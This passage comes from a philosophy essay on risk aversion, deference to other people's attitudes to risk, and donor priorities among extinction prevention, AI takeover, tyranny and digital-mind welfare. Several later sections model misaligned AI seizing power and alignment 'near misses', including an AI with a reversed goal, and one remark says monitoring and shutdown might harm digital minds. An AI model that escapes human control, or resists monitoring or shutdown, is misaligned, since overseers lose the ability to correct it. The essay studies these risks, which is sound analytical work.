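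Pettigrew offers the average only as an illustration, and other methods would give him the result he needs. For example, averaging the exponents of a group split evenly between 1 and 2 gives 1.5, which is enough. Buchak's default, which uses the lowest value that any reasonable risk function gives at each probability, is also enough. But the conclusion then depends more on how we combine people's attitudes than on what those attitudes are.

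### Whether deference serves anyone's interests

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we have much reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. On Buchak's account, an attitude to risk is a judgment about how to pursue one's goals, not one of those goals, so overriding it need not harm a person's interests. Legal proxies and elected representatives may have a special duty to respect it, but donors don't have either role.

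Suppose the doctor in Thoma's example chooses the gamble for a risk-averse patient, who then loses no years of life. If the patient cared only about years of life, they got everything they wanted. But if they also disliked the chance of a large loss for its own sake, the doctor deprived them of something they valued, and whatever reason we have to respect their other values applies to this one too.

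This second view of risk attitudes would help the case for deference, but it fits badly with Pettigrew's model, which requires attitudes to risk to be separate from what makes an outcome good. If exposure to risk is bad for people in itself, a totalist has to include it in total welfare, which would change the values of the four futures.

Respect for autonomy might still be a reason to defer to a person's attitudes to risk, even if those attitudes concern only the means to their ends. Thoma doubts this, since a friend who shops for someone who always picks the left-hand of two identical lettuces has no duty to do the same. Attitudes to risk may matter more to a person's character than a habit like this, but a cautious person might still be content for someone acting on their behalf to take more risks.

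Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent better explains the hikers case. This duty also allows a doctor to perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how risk-averse the patient is, a case that is awkward for Pettigrew. And it explains why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, which Pettigrew can allow only because he limits his principle to harmful choices.

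Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that this duty exists, and even if it did, it wouldn't obviously favor preventing extinction, because nobody in a long, miserable future would have consented to it. But the example of the hikers can't show that we must adopt other people's attitudes to risk if a more familiar duty supports the same verdict.

It is also hard to justify giving more weight to complaints that we took too much risk than to complaints that we took too little. Buchak admits that she can't explain this asymmetry and relies on examples like the carpool. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we could instead use the average reasonable attitude, or rank one option above another only if all reasonable attitudes agree. Under the second rule, neither of Pettigrew's charities would rank above the other, because people with exponents of 1 and 2 disagree about them.

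According to Thoma, Buchak has since suggested that choosing for another person resembles distributing goods among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. Thoma replies that this would justify caution even for someone we know to be bold, which the Risk Principle forbids. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) again argued that taking risks for others is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people, and used this connection to develop a general form for principles that cover both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

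### Choices that change who will exist

Deference faces another difficulty when our choices determine which people, and therefore which attitudes to risk, will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding whether to have a child in their turbulent twenties or their stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. The later child would be a different person who would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk.

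The values in the next table are invented. A very happy life is worth 10, a very unhappy one −10, and a satisfactory one 2. The earlier child's risk function is r(p) = p², and the later child's is r(p) = √p.

| Choice | Possible lives | Value by the earlier child's attitude | Value by the later child's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the earlier child | Even chance of 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |
| Have the later child | 2 for certain | 2 | 2 |

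If the parent has the earlier child, that child's attitude implies that they should have waited, and if they wait, the later child's attitude implies that they shouldn't have. So either choice is wrong, and the parent can't work out what they ought to do until they know which choice they will make.

One possible solution is to judge each option by the attitudes that would exist if we chose it. Under this rule, having the earlier child in the table is worth −5 and waiting is worth 2, so the parent should wait. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the rule can recommend a worse prospect. Suppose any child will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, but a child in a quiet suburb will grow up cautious and a child in the city will grow up bold. Either life would be slightly better in the suburb, by 1. The suburb is worth −4 by the cautious child's attitude and the city is worth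 4.1 by the bold child's, so under this rule the parent should move to the city, even though the chances are the same there and both possible lives are worse.

Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem. He says that if we would reject a risk on behalf of each possible population taken alone, we should also reject it when we don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be risk-averse, and the puzzles arise even if all of them are risk-averse but to different degrees. We could avoid the puzzles by consulting only people alive now. But then the presumed caution of future people, which was Buchak's reason for requiring caution, would no longer matter.

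### Respecting each person or adding up the total

Even if everyone had the same attitude to risk and we knew what it was, we would still have to decide where to apply it. Mogensen distinguishes two calculations. The first, the risk-weighted expectation of total welfare, adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies the risk function to the totals. The second, the total of each person's risk-weighted expected welfare, applies the risk function to each person's prospects and then adds up the results. Pettigrew uses the first.

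The two calculations differ in the earlier case of Afryea and Beom-seok, who share the Allais preferences. The table gives their welfare for each ticket, on the same scale as before, and the REUs under r(p) = p².

| Policy | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the gamble they reject | Afryea | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9901 |
| | Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0121 |
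| | Total welfare | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Both get the gamble they prefer | Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Beom-seok | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| | Total welfare | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.02 |

The sum of the individual REUs is higher under the policy that both people prefer, but the REU of total welfare is the same under both, so a totalist is indifferent.

Mogensen argues that respect for others' attitudes to risk favors the policy that both people prefer. So the calculation that favors this policy is the one that fits the motivation for the Risk Principle, but a totalist can't use it. A totalist can use Pettigrew's calculation instead, but it permits choosing against both people's wishes for no gain in welfare.

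Pettigrew had already considered an objection about unanimity. In his example, a fair coin decides whether someone gains 12 units or loses 8. If Ann takes the gamble, Bob gets 0. If Bob takes it, Ann gets 1. Ann is risk-neutral and prefers to take the gamble herself, because its expected value is 2 and she would get only 1 if Bob took it. Bob, who is risk-averse with an exponent of 1.4, values the gamble at −0.42 and also prefers that Ann take it. But total welfare is 1 unit higher if Bob takes it, however the coin lands. Any plausible rule for maximizing total welfare, including expected utility, will therefore go against their shared preference. Pettigrew concludes that conflicts with unanimity are no special problem for his view.

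This is a good defense of totalism, but it doesn't address Mogensen's objection that a principle based on respect for unanimous preferences can't permit overriding them. He accepts that a totalist may sometimes have to do so.

*Utilitarianism and risk* (Pettigrew 2023) replies to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper by comparing attitudes to risk with beliefs. Suppose we must choose for Asa and Bea between 2 units of total welfare for certain and a gamble that yields 5 if a stock index rises and 0 if it doesn't. Both are rational, but Asa thinks the chance of a rise is 50% and Bea thinks it is 25%, so Asa expects 2.5 units from the gamble and Bea expects 1.25. Totalism doesn't determine whose probability to use, so Pettigrew thinks we may look for one that we can justify to both, and that doing so adds nothing to what we value. He proposes to choose a risk function in the same way. On this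 view, we owe people a justification for the risk function, but the choice that follows from it may still go against their wishes because they were each considering only their own welfare.

In the published paper, Mogensen answers that if promoting good outcomes is our only source of moral reasons, and that aim doesn't favor any of the reasonable risk functions, then morality doesn't favor any of them. A duty to use a risk function that we can justify to other people needs another source, such as respect. Anyone moved by respect would be reluctant to give Afryea and Beom-seok the gambles they reject. Telling them that we used their own risk function would be a poor excuse, since every risk function ranks the two policies equally.

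Mogensen's argument is stronger. Pettigrew could use unanimous preference to break ties, but he would still have to choose gambles that everyone rejects if they produced the slightest gain in total welfare. A totalist can consistently accept that, but it is hard to see why a totalist who does would also have a duty to adopt other people's caution.

### People who may never exist

Pettigrew can't repair the argument simply by switching to the total of each person's risk-weighted expected welfare. That total requires a level of welfare for each person in every outcome, but almost everyone in the long futures is absent from at least one outcome. A person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they never exist, so their risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined, and so is any total that includes it. The expectation of total welfare avoids the problem because, for each outcome, we add up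 only the welfare of the people who exist in it.

We could ignore the risk attitudes of everyone who might not exist. Mogensen finds that reasonable, but then respect for people's attitudes to risk has little bearing on the long-run future. Other philosophers assign a welfare of zero to people in outcomes where they never exist. Mogensen finds it incredible that a nonexistent person could have a level of welfare, or of anything else we measure.

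Assigning zero would also have extreme results. Which particular people exist depends on countless accidents, so each possible person has only a tiny chance of existing. If r(p) = p^1.5, a possible person with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a happy life gives it a weight of 10⁻⁴⁵, but would give an equally unhappy life with the same chance a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰. Happy lives would count for almost nothing compared with unhappy ones, and having a child would be bad for possible people overall if it carried even a slight risk of misery.

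Mogensen considers one more repair. For each possible population, we could work out its members' risk-weighted prospects on the assumption that this population exists, add these up, and then apply the risk function to the results. An example from Timothy Luke Williamson shows a problem with this. There are three equally likely states, and everyone has the risk function r(p) = p².

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
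|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists, or has a life worth 1 |

If Csaba doesn't exist in state 3, each state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, so the option is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. If Csaba does exist there, states 2 and 3 have the same population, and we have to evaluate them together. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 each, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so the whole option is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding a life worth living, without changing anyone else's, makes the option look worse. The repair fails because REU requires finely described outcomes, and grouping states by population combines outcomes that differ in welfare.

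### Own attitude or risk neutrality

Without a duty to defer, donors might be free to use their own attitude to risk, as in Pettigrew's first argument. Thoma reports that the philosopher Luc Bovens defends this freedom because he thinks people may reasonably refuse to let a disaster happen while they are responsible for others. She notes that if the choice of attitude belongs to decision-makers, they should also be allowed to take more risk than the affected people would. A risk-neutral donor could then fund extinction prevention without considering how cautious future people will be, but a risk-averse donor would still have to answer Pettigrew's first argument.

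Alternatively, morality might require us to be risk-neutral when we choose for others, even if we may be cautious in our own affairs. Mogensen's two calculations then give the same result whenever the population is fixed and everyone assigns the same probabilities. When the population varies, a totalist can still use the expected total. Thoma observes that applying a neutral attitude to everyone avoids some of the conflicts caused by respecting people's different attitudes to risk. Under this requirement, every totalist would value the safety gift at about 10,000 lives, whatever their private attitude to risk.

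Consistency alone doesn't establish the requirement. Afryea and Beom-seok prefer the same policy, but risk neutrality implies that the two policies are equally good. That is easier to accept if, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest, attitudes to risk don't express people's interests. Thoma also discusses a result by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat that gives some support to using a single attitude to risk when choosing for others, but that attitude could be neutral or risk-averse.

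Buchak mentions the possibility that a group must always use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude, whatever its members' attitudes are. In Pettigrew's model, this rule would make extinction preferable for everyone and avoid the problems of combining attitudes. But the rule's defenders would need a reason for caution that doesn't appeal to the attitudes of the people affected.

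## Whether avoiding the worst futures means accepting extinction, and what AI changes

Pettigrew's argument compares ending humanity with preserving it. But a donor who fears a long miserable future could also work against whatever would make it miserable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest targeting permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. They argue that this may well be a better response to the danger than extinction, even for someone who is very risk-averse.

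### Working directly against misery

Suppose two projects remove the same amount of probability from the miserable future. The first adds it to extinction, and the second adds it to the mediocre and happy futures. The second project stochastically dominates the first, because it moves the same probability to better outcomes. Every totalist should therefore prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk.

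On Pettigrew's numbers, with an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation gains 15.2 million units by making misery less likely and loses 6.3 million by making happy and mediocre futures less likely, for a net gain of 8.9 million. A project that moved the same probability from misery to the mediocre future would gain 15.2 million, so it would match the foundation even if it reduced the probability of misery by only 59% as much. An exponent of 2 represents a more cautious donor, who gives less weight to the happy futures that extinction rules out, so the project would have to reduce the probability of misery by about 90% as much as the foundation does.

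Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction might achieve a larger reduction, because it prevents every later tyranny, while a tyranny that people defeat can return. But they doubt that anyone could bring about the peaceful end that Pettigrew imagines. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that his plan would need everyone to comply and nobody to conceive by accident. More realistic routes to extinction include burning fossil fuels as fast as possible, building weapons for a future war between great powers, and rushing toward advanced AI. Each might leave survivors in a worse world.

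Even a slight risk of causing the miserable future would defeat the purpose. With an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation's gain disappears if its work adds one unit of probability to the miserable future for every 17 million units it adds to extinction. A donor who accepts Pettigrew's ranking of a painless extinction above survival therefore has no good way to act on it. This doesn't refute the ranking itself, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say they leave open.

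### Doom on two planets

Extinction would also end humanity's chance to prevent misery elsewhere. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two-planet example, REU treats the loss of that chance as a benefit. With r(p) = p², dying out now is worth −2. Waiting for a technology that could stop civilization from arising on the other planet, and that has an even chance of working, is worth

−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

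The next table varies the chance that the technology works. For comparison, the last column shows the values for someone who maximizes expected utility but counts a dystopia as −240 instead of −100. This person also values the other planet's gamble at −2.

| Chance that the technology works | Value of waiting under REU | Value of waiting under expected utility, with dystopia at −240 |
|---|---|---|
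| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −12.4 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | −15.5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −11.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The person who gives extra weight to suffering always gains from waiting, but the REU maximizer prefers extinction now unless the technology has at least a 97% chance of working. Buchak has defended REU maximizers who refuse free information by arguing that information can mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that waiting for a new ability carries no such risk.

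They contrast their result with the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that anyone who fully grasped the world's suffering would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. Concern about suffering gives us a reason to survive long enough to help others, and aversion to risk can remove that reason. So a donor whose real concern is suffering should be wary of using REU to express it.

### What an AI catastrophe might leave behind

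An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successors, at least until intelligent life evolved again. In an AI takeover, AI systems outside human control would seize effectively all power, and the future could still contain vast amounts of welfare.

Humans might survive an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. The main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. A reader who replied to the essay put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10–15%.

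In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) describes a shift in longtermists' attention from extinction toward dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. MacAskill replied that humanity would survive most AI takeovers, and that in essentially all of them AI would still spread to the stars. In his view, AI safety is mainly about who guides the future.

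Other longtermists disagree. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), the donor Greg Colbourn estimated a chance of about 90% that misaligned AI will wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments enforce a global moratorium. He also doubted that the AI systems left behind would matter morally.

For a totalist, whether some humans survive matters less than how many beings live afterward and how well they live. If humanity lost control of its civilization but a billion people at a time lived good lives on Earth for a billion years, they would account for all 10¹⁶ lives in the example of the two gifts. Machine minds could outnumber these people, if such minds can have experiences.

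Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, defined in the survey as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 65% probability that someone will create them by 2100. Assuming the first one arrives by 2040, the median expert expected digital minds to have as much collective capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

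The experts disagreed about whether that welfare would be good. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their average forecast for the first decade was 4.4, but 20% expected the net result to be negative. Developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, or might neglect their welfare and make them suffer during training. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, and a ten-year forecast is weak evidence about the next billion years.

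We can add these possibilities to the example by replacing extinction with AI takeover. Humans keep control with probability 0.9, in which case there are 10¹⁶ good lives. The safety gift moves 10⁻¹² of probability from takeover to human control.

| Result of an AI takeover | Total welfare after takeover | Risk-neutral value of the safety gift | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, and machines that feel nothing | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 18,000 |
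| Good lives for humans or machines, half the total under human control | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Good machine lives, twice the total under human control | 2 × 10¹⁶ | −10,000 | −2,000 |
| Miserable lives for humans or machines | −10¹⁶ | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| Even chance of very good or very bad lives | 10¹⁶ or −10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 19,000 |

Only the case in the first row resembles an asteroid strike. In the third row, a totalist should want the AI to take over, although risk aversion weakens this preference because the best future is now unlikely. In the last two rows, takeover can produce the worst outcome, so preventing takeover insures against it.

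This matters for Pettigrew's argument, because in his model extinction rules out misery. An AI takeover doesn't. Let pₕ and mₕ be the chances of a long happy future and a long miserable one if humans keep control, and let pₜ and mₜ be the same chances after a takeover. Moving a small probability δ from takeover to human control changes the REU of the world by approximately

V × δ × [r′(p) × (pₕ − pₜ) − r′(1 − m) × (mₕ − mₜ)],

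where p and m are the overall probabilities of the two futures and V is the size of each. In Pettigrew's model, pₜ and mₜ are both zero. But if takeover is at least as likely as human control to lead to misery, and less likely to lead to happiness, preventing it raises REU for every convex risk function. A donor who would welcome a painless extinction could then still have good reason to fund AI safety.

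### Three cases

Pettigrew assumes that an AI catastrophe leaves nothing behind. On that assumption, preventing it raises REU if pᵏ > m(1 − m)ᵏ⁻¹, the break-even condition derived from his model. The table applies this condition to three invented cases in which all the remaining probability belongs to futures with a value near zero.

| Probability of a long happy future | Probability of a long miserable future | Break-even exponent | Compared with Buchak's limit of about 2.6 |
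|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 21.6 | Far above |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.6 | Above |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.0 | Below |

In the first case, only an absurdly cautious donor would favor extinction. With an exponent of 21.6, the birdwatcher Sheila would give up a 90% chance of seeing 100 new species to be sure of seeing 11. In the second case, misery is five times as likely as in the first, but a donor with an exponent within Buchak's limit would still favor survival. The third case has the same probability of misery as the first and the same 10-to-1 odds of happiness against misery as the second. Yet a donor with an exponent between 2.0 and 2.6 would prefer extinction, because the happy future is unlikely.

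The third result depends on giving the other 89% of futures almost no value. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of a future a tenth as good as the happy one, and a 5% chance of a future a tenth as bad as the miserable one. Good futures are still 10 times as likely as bad ones, but the break-even exponent rises to 3.9, above Buchak's limit.

The break-even exponent also rises if AI takeover can lead to misery. In the original third case, suppose that AI takes over with probability 0.1 and takeover never leads to the happy future. If misery is half as likely after a takeover as under human control, the break-even exponent is 2.3. If it is 90% as likely, the exponent is 3.1. If it is equally likely, no exponent makes letting AI take over the better choice.

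### Estimates of AI risk

Published estimates of AI risk vary widely and often combine extinction with disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

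Recent estimates from people who work on AI are often higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which could include outcomes other than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates as high as 99.9% and notes that definitions of "doom" vary.

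The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert put the probability at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and at 1% and 2% if it advances slowly. This definition of catastrophe excludes a takeover that kills few people and includes disasters from which civilization would recover.

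*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the 2023 question from 241 language models, with a median of 10%. The answers probably reflect published surveys and the developers' training choices, so their agreement is poor evidence about the actual risk.

If we treat the researchers' 5% as a probability of takeover and apply Redwood Research's estimate, the chance of human extinction is about 1.25%. In the two-gift example with only survival and extinction, the safety gift's multiplier under r(p) = p² is 1.9 at a risk of 5%, 1.5 at 25%, and 0.2 at Colbourn's 90%. The value of safety work can therefore change considerably with the estimate used, but none of these estimates measures the chance of a long miserable future. A risk-averse totalist needs that probability to apply the break-even condition, and must estimate it mostly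 by personal judgment.

### Survival and the quality of the future

MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as survival itself. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, and that if it does, the future is worth on average 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

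That comparison is risk-neutral, and the effect of risk aversion depends on how the average of 10% arises. If survival is certain to bring a future worth 10% of the best, r(p) = p² reduces the advantage from 36 times to 16 times. If survival instead brings a 10% chance of the best future and is otherwise worth nothing, the advantage rises to 176 times, because solving the second problem makes an unlikely success likely. But nobody can solve either problem completely, and MacAskill considers low tractability the main weakness of his case for improving the future.

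He also suspects that making good futures better usually deserves more priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create terrible things. A risk-averse totalist has a reason to give more weight to preventing suffering. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of the best future from 5% to 6% adds 0.0011 times that future's value. Lowering the chance of an equally large miserable future from 2% to 1% adds 0.0197 times that value, about 18 times as much. A risk-neutral totalist would value the two changes equally.

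*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the Forethought website, presents a case in which preventing extinction makes the future worse. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian control would permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%. A risk-neutral totalist should reject it, since a 99% chance of full value is better than 95% of that value for certain. A risk-averse totalist should accept it only if their exponent is above 5.1, well beyond Buchak's limit. If the government might also become a miserable tyranny, even that much risk aversion might not justify accepting it.

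### Which AI work a cautious totalist would favor

We can compare kinds of AI work by giving each outcome a probability. Suppose humans keep control with probability 0.84. This includes a 0.3 chance of a great future, a 0.5 chance of a modest one that is a tenth as good, a 0.02 chance of permanent tyranny, and a 0.02 chance of a civilization that depends on suffering digital minds. AI takes over with probability 0.16. This includes a 0.15 chance of a future with almost no welfare and a 0.01 chance of one with vast suffering. Tyranny, the civilization with suffering digital minds, and the takeover with vast suffering are each as bad as the great future is good.

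The table shows the value of removing 1% of each risk, in ten-thousandths of the value of the great future. When a project reduces the probability of a bad outcome, the removed probability goes to the other outcomes under human control in proportion to their original probabilities. The last row shows the value of turning 1% of modest futures into great ones.

| Work | Risk-neutral | Exponent 2 | Exponent 2.6 |
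|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Preventing permanent tyranny | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Protecting digital minds | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Turning modest futures into great ones | 45 | 27 | 17 |

Risk aversion favors work against tyranny and the mistreatment of digital minds because this work prevents the worst outcomes. It slightly lowers the value of preventing AI takeover, since most takeovers in the example leave almost nothing and human control also risks misery. But if half of all takeovers led to vast suffering, preventing takeover would be worth 13.9 to a risk-neutral totalist and 18.3 to a risk-averse one with an exponent of 2. Improving modest futures loses the most value under risk aversion. It still ranks first if a donor can improve 1% of those futures as easily as remove 1% of the other risks, but it seems doubtful that the two are equally easy.

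A cautious totalist should therefore favor preventing AI takeover if they expect it to cause vast suffering. If they expect it to leave an empty world, the case for working against tyranny and on behalf of digital minds is stronger than it would be under risk neutrality. The choice also depends on how much money each field already has. In the reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities spend 10 to 100 times as much money and labor on AI safety as on preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power. When he asked 16 people at a meeting on existential security to rank causes, AI-enabled concentration of power came first, misaligned AI second and the welfare and rights of AI seventh. The sample is too small to show what experts think.

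Preventing tyranny matters for the long-term future only if a tyranny could last. Hutchinson points out that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and that AI might remove this limit by making rulers immortal. But she also notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill thought some set of institutions or values was more likely to become permanent this century than humanity was to go extinct. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This is evidence only about the near term, since authoritarian states can become democratic again.

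Protecting digital minds could help or hinder efforts to prevent AI takeover, and the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey reached little agreement on which. An AI that shares human goals needs less coercive control, and methods for understanding how it works could also help people detect suffering. But monitoring and shutdown might harm digital minds, and rules that protect them could make AI harder to control, so a donor can't assume that the benefits in the table can be added together.

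### When partial success makes things worse

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI that places no value on conscious beings might create few of them. If researchers get it to value happy minds but define happiness incorrectly, it might fill space with beings that have severe mental illnesses. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls such outcomes near misses. In an extreme version, an error reverses the sign of the AI's goal, so the AI tries to minimize everything people value.

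The risk of a near miss is low when nobody tries to align AI and disappears when alignment is perfect, so it must peak somewhere in between. More alignment research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on. The essay doesn't conclude that alignment research is harmful. An AI with unrelated goals might also cause suffering, for example by simulating animals in pain for some practical purpose. A partly aligned AI might avoid the worst agony.

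Alignment could preserve bad values even without a technical mistake. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with current values could make society's neglect of suffering permanent. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good long-term outcomes don't require perfect alignment, but that a mostly aligned AI wouldn't necessarily produce a mostly good future.

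A risk-averse totalist should tolerate a lower rate of near misses than a risk-neutral one. In the example above, suppose alignment work prevents takeovers that would have left almost no welfare, but some of the rescued worlds become near misses as bad as the great future is good, while the others turn out like the rest of the futures under human control. For a risk-neutral totalist, the work is worthwhile if near misses make up less than 27% of the rescued worlds. The limit falls to 12% with an exponent of 2 and 7% with an exponent of 2.6. A risk-averse totalist donor should therefore put more of their money into research on avoiding near misses, such as designing an AI's goals so a small error can't turn them into their opposite.

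## Aversion to making no difference oneself

Many donors who call themselves risk-averse worry more about their own money achieving nothing than about how history might turn out. Rethink Priorities, which has simulated how this attitude affects the choice of causes, defines it as an aversion to our actions doing no tangible good or, worse, causing harm. These donors will usually rank the two gifts in the opposite order from donors who are risk-averse about the world.

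### What counts as one's own difference

Making a difference can mean taking part in an event oneself. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child in danger of drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta wants to be the one who does good, so she jumps in first. She has a large direct effect on the child, but the child would have been safer if she had let Abdullah go instead.

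Difference-making risk aversion instead measures the difference an act makes, which is how much better the outcome is if one acts than if one does nothing. By this measure, Jacinta makes things slightly worse. The two measures can also favor different careers. The talk presenting Greaves and colleagues' work describes an animal lover who could work in a shelter or take a bank job and pay for three shelter workers. The bank job involves less contact with animals but makes a larger difference to them.

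Even this measure can lead to strange wishes. Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, 20 people are in danger and his help saves 6 of them. If it is mild, 3 people are in danger and his help saves 2. Someone who always prefers to make a larger difference would hope for the severe landslide, in which 14 people die instead of 1. An AI safety researcher with the same preference would hope that AI turns out to be dangerous. Greaves and colleagues don't base their argument on this example, because Jon can't choose the size of the landslide, and if he could, preventing the severe one would count toward the difference he makes. But when people don't know what their acts will achieve, a desire to make a difference can also lead to worse choices.

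### The two gifts again

The safety gift has a 10⁻¹² chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen, which would add 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁰ lives. Otherwise it adds nothing. If a donor applies r(p) = p² to this difference, the gift is worth

(10⁻¹²)² × (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁰) ≈ 10⁻⁸ lives.

The health gift adds one life whatever happens, so it is worth 1, which is 100 million times as much as the safety gift. A donor who instead applies the same risk function to total welfare values the safety gift at about 18,000 lives.

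The two donors disagree because they apply the risk function r to different probabilities. The donor who cares about the world considers how much the gift raises the chance of survival from 0.9, where r is steep, while the donor who cares about their own difference considers how much it raises the chance of success from zero, where r is almost flat. A value function that flattens as the difference grows has the same effect. If a donor values each difference at its square root, the safety gift has an expected value of 10⁻¹² × 10⁸ = 10⁻⁴, the same as adding 10⁻⁸ lives for certain.

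The health gift wins for only some sizes of future. The next table shows the exponent k above which a donor who applies r(p) = pᵏ to the difference they make themselves would prefer the health gift. The last column uses the reduction in risk that the cost of saving one life would buy, based on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

| Lives if humanity survives | Gift lowers the risk by 10⁻¹² | Gift lowers the risk by 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
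|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 2.31 |
| 10⁵² | 4.33 | 5 |

If the future holds 10²⁴ beings, which is Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a donor with an exponent of 2 should still choose AI safety, because that gift would be worth about 1,600 lives. This kind of risk aversion lowers the value of safety work enormously, but favors the health gift only if the future is small enough or the donor is cautious enough. A donor needs a value function with an upper limit to refuse such a long shot no matter how large the future might be.

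Buchak's three programs, which all have the same expected utility, show what this attitude leaves out. The table below gives their values under r(p) = p².

| Program | Difference it makes | Value to someone risk-averse about the world | Value to someone risk-averse about their own difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 0.01 chance of adding 100 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| Steady increase | 0.8 chance of adding 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
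| Existential lottery ticket | 0.01 chance of adding 100 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make ranks the steady program first and is indifferent between the other two. Both offer the same chance of adding 100 units, and the measure does not depend on whether the world would otherwise have been terrible or neutral.

### Evie and Mustafa

Greaves and colleagues use two imaginary donors to explain why people who want to do the most good often avoid long shots. One of them, Evie, has $1,000 and thinks that preventing extinction has by far the highest expected value. But she thinks the chance that her gift would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, while a health charity has a much better chance of doing a modest amount of good. If Evie chooses the health charity because the alternative is too risky, she must mean the risk that her own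 gift achieves nothing. Her estimate is also very pessimistic. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that giving $1,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹¹, which is 10 trillion times Evie's estimate.

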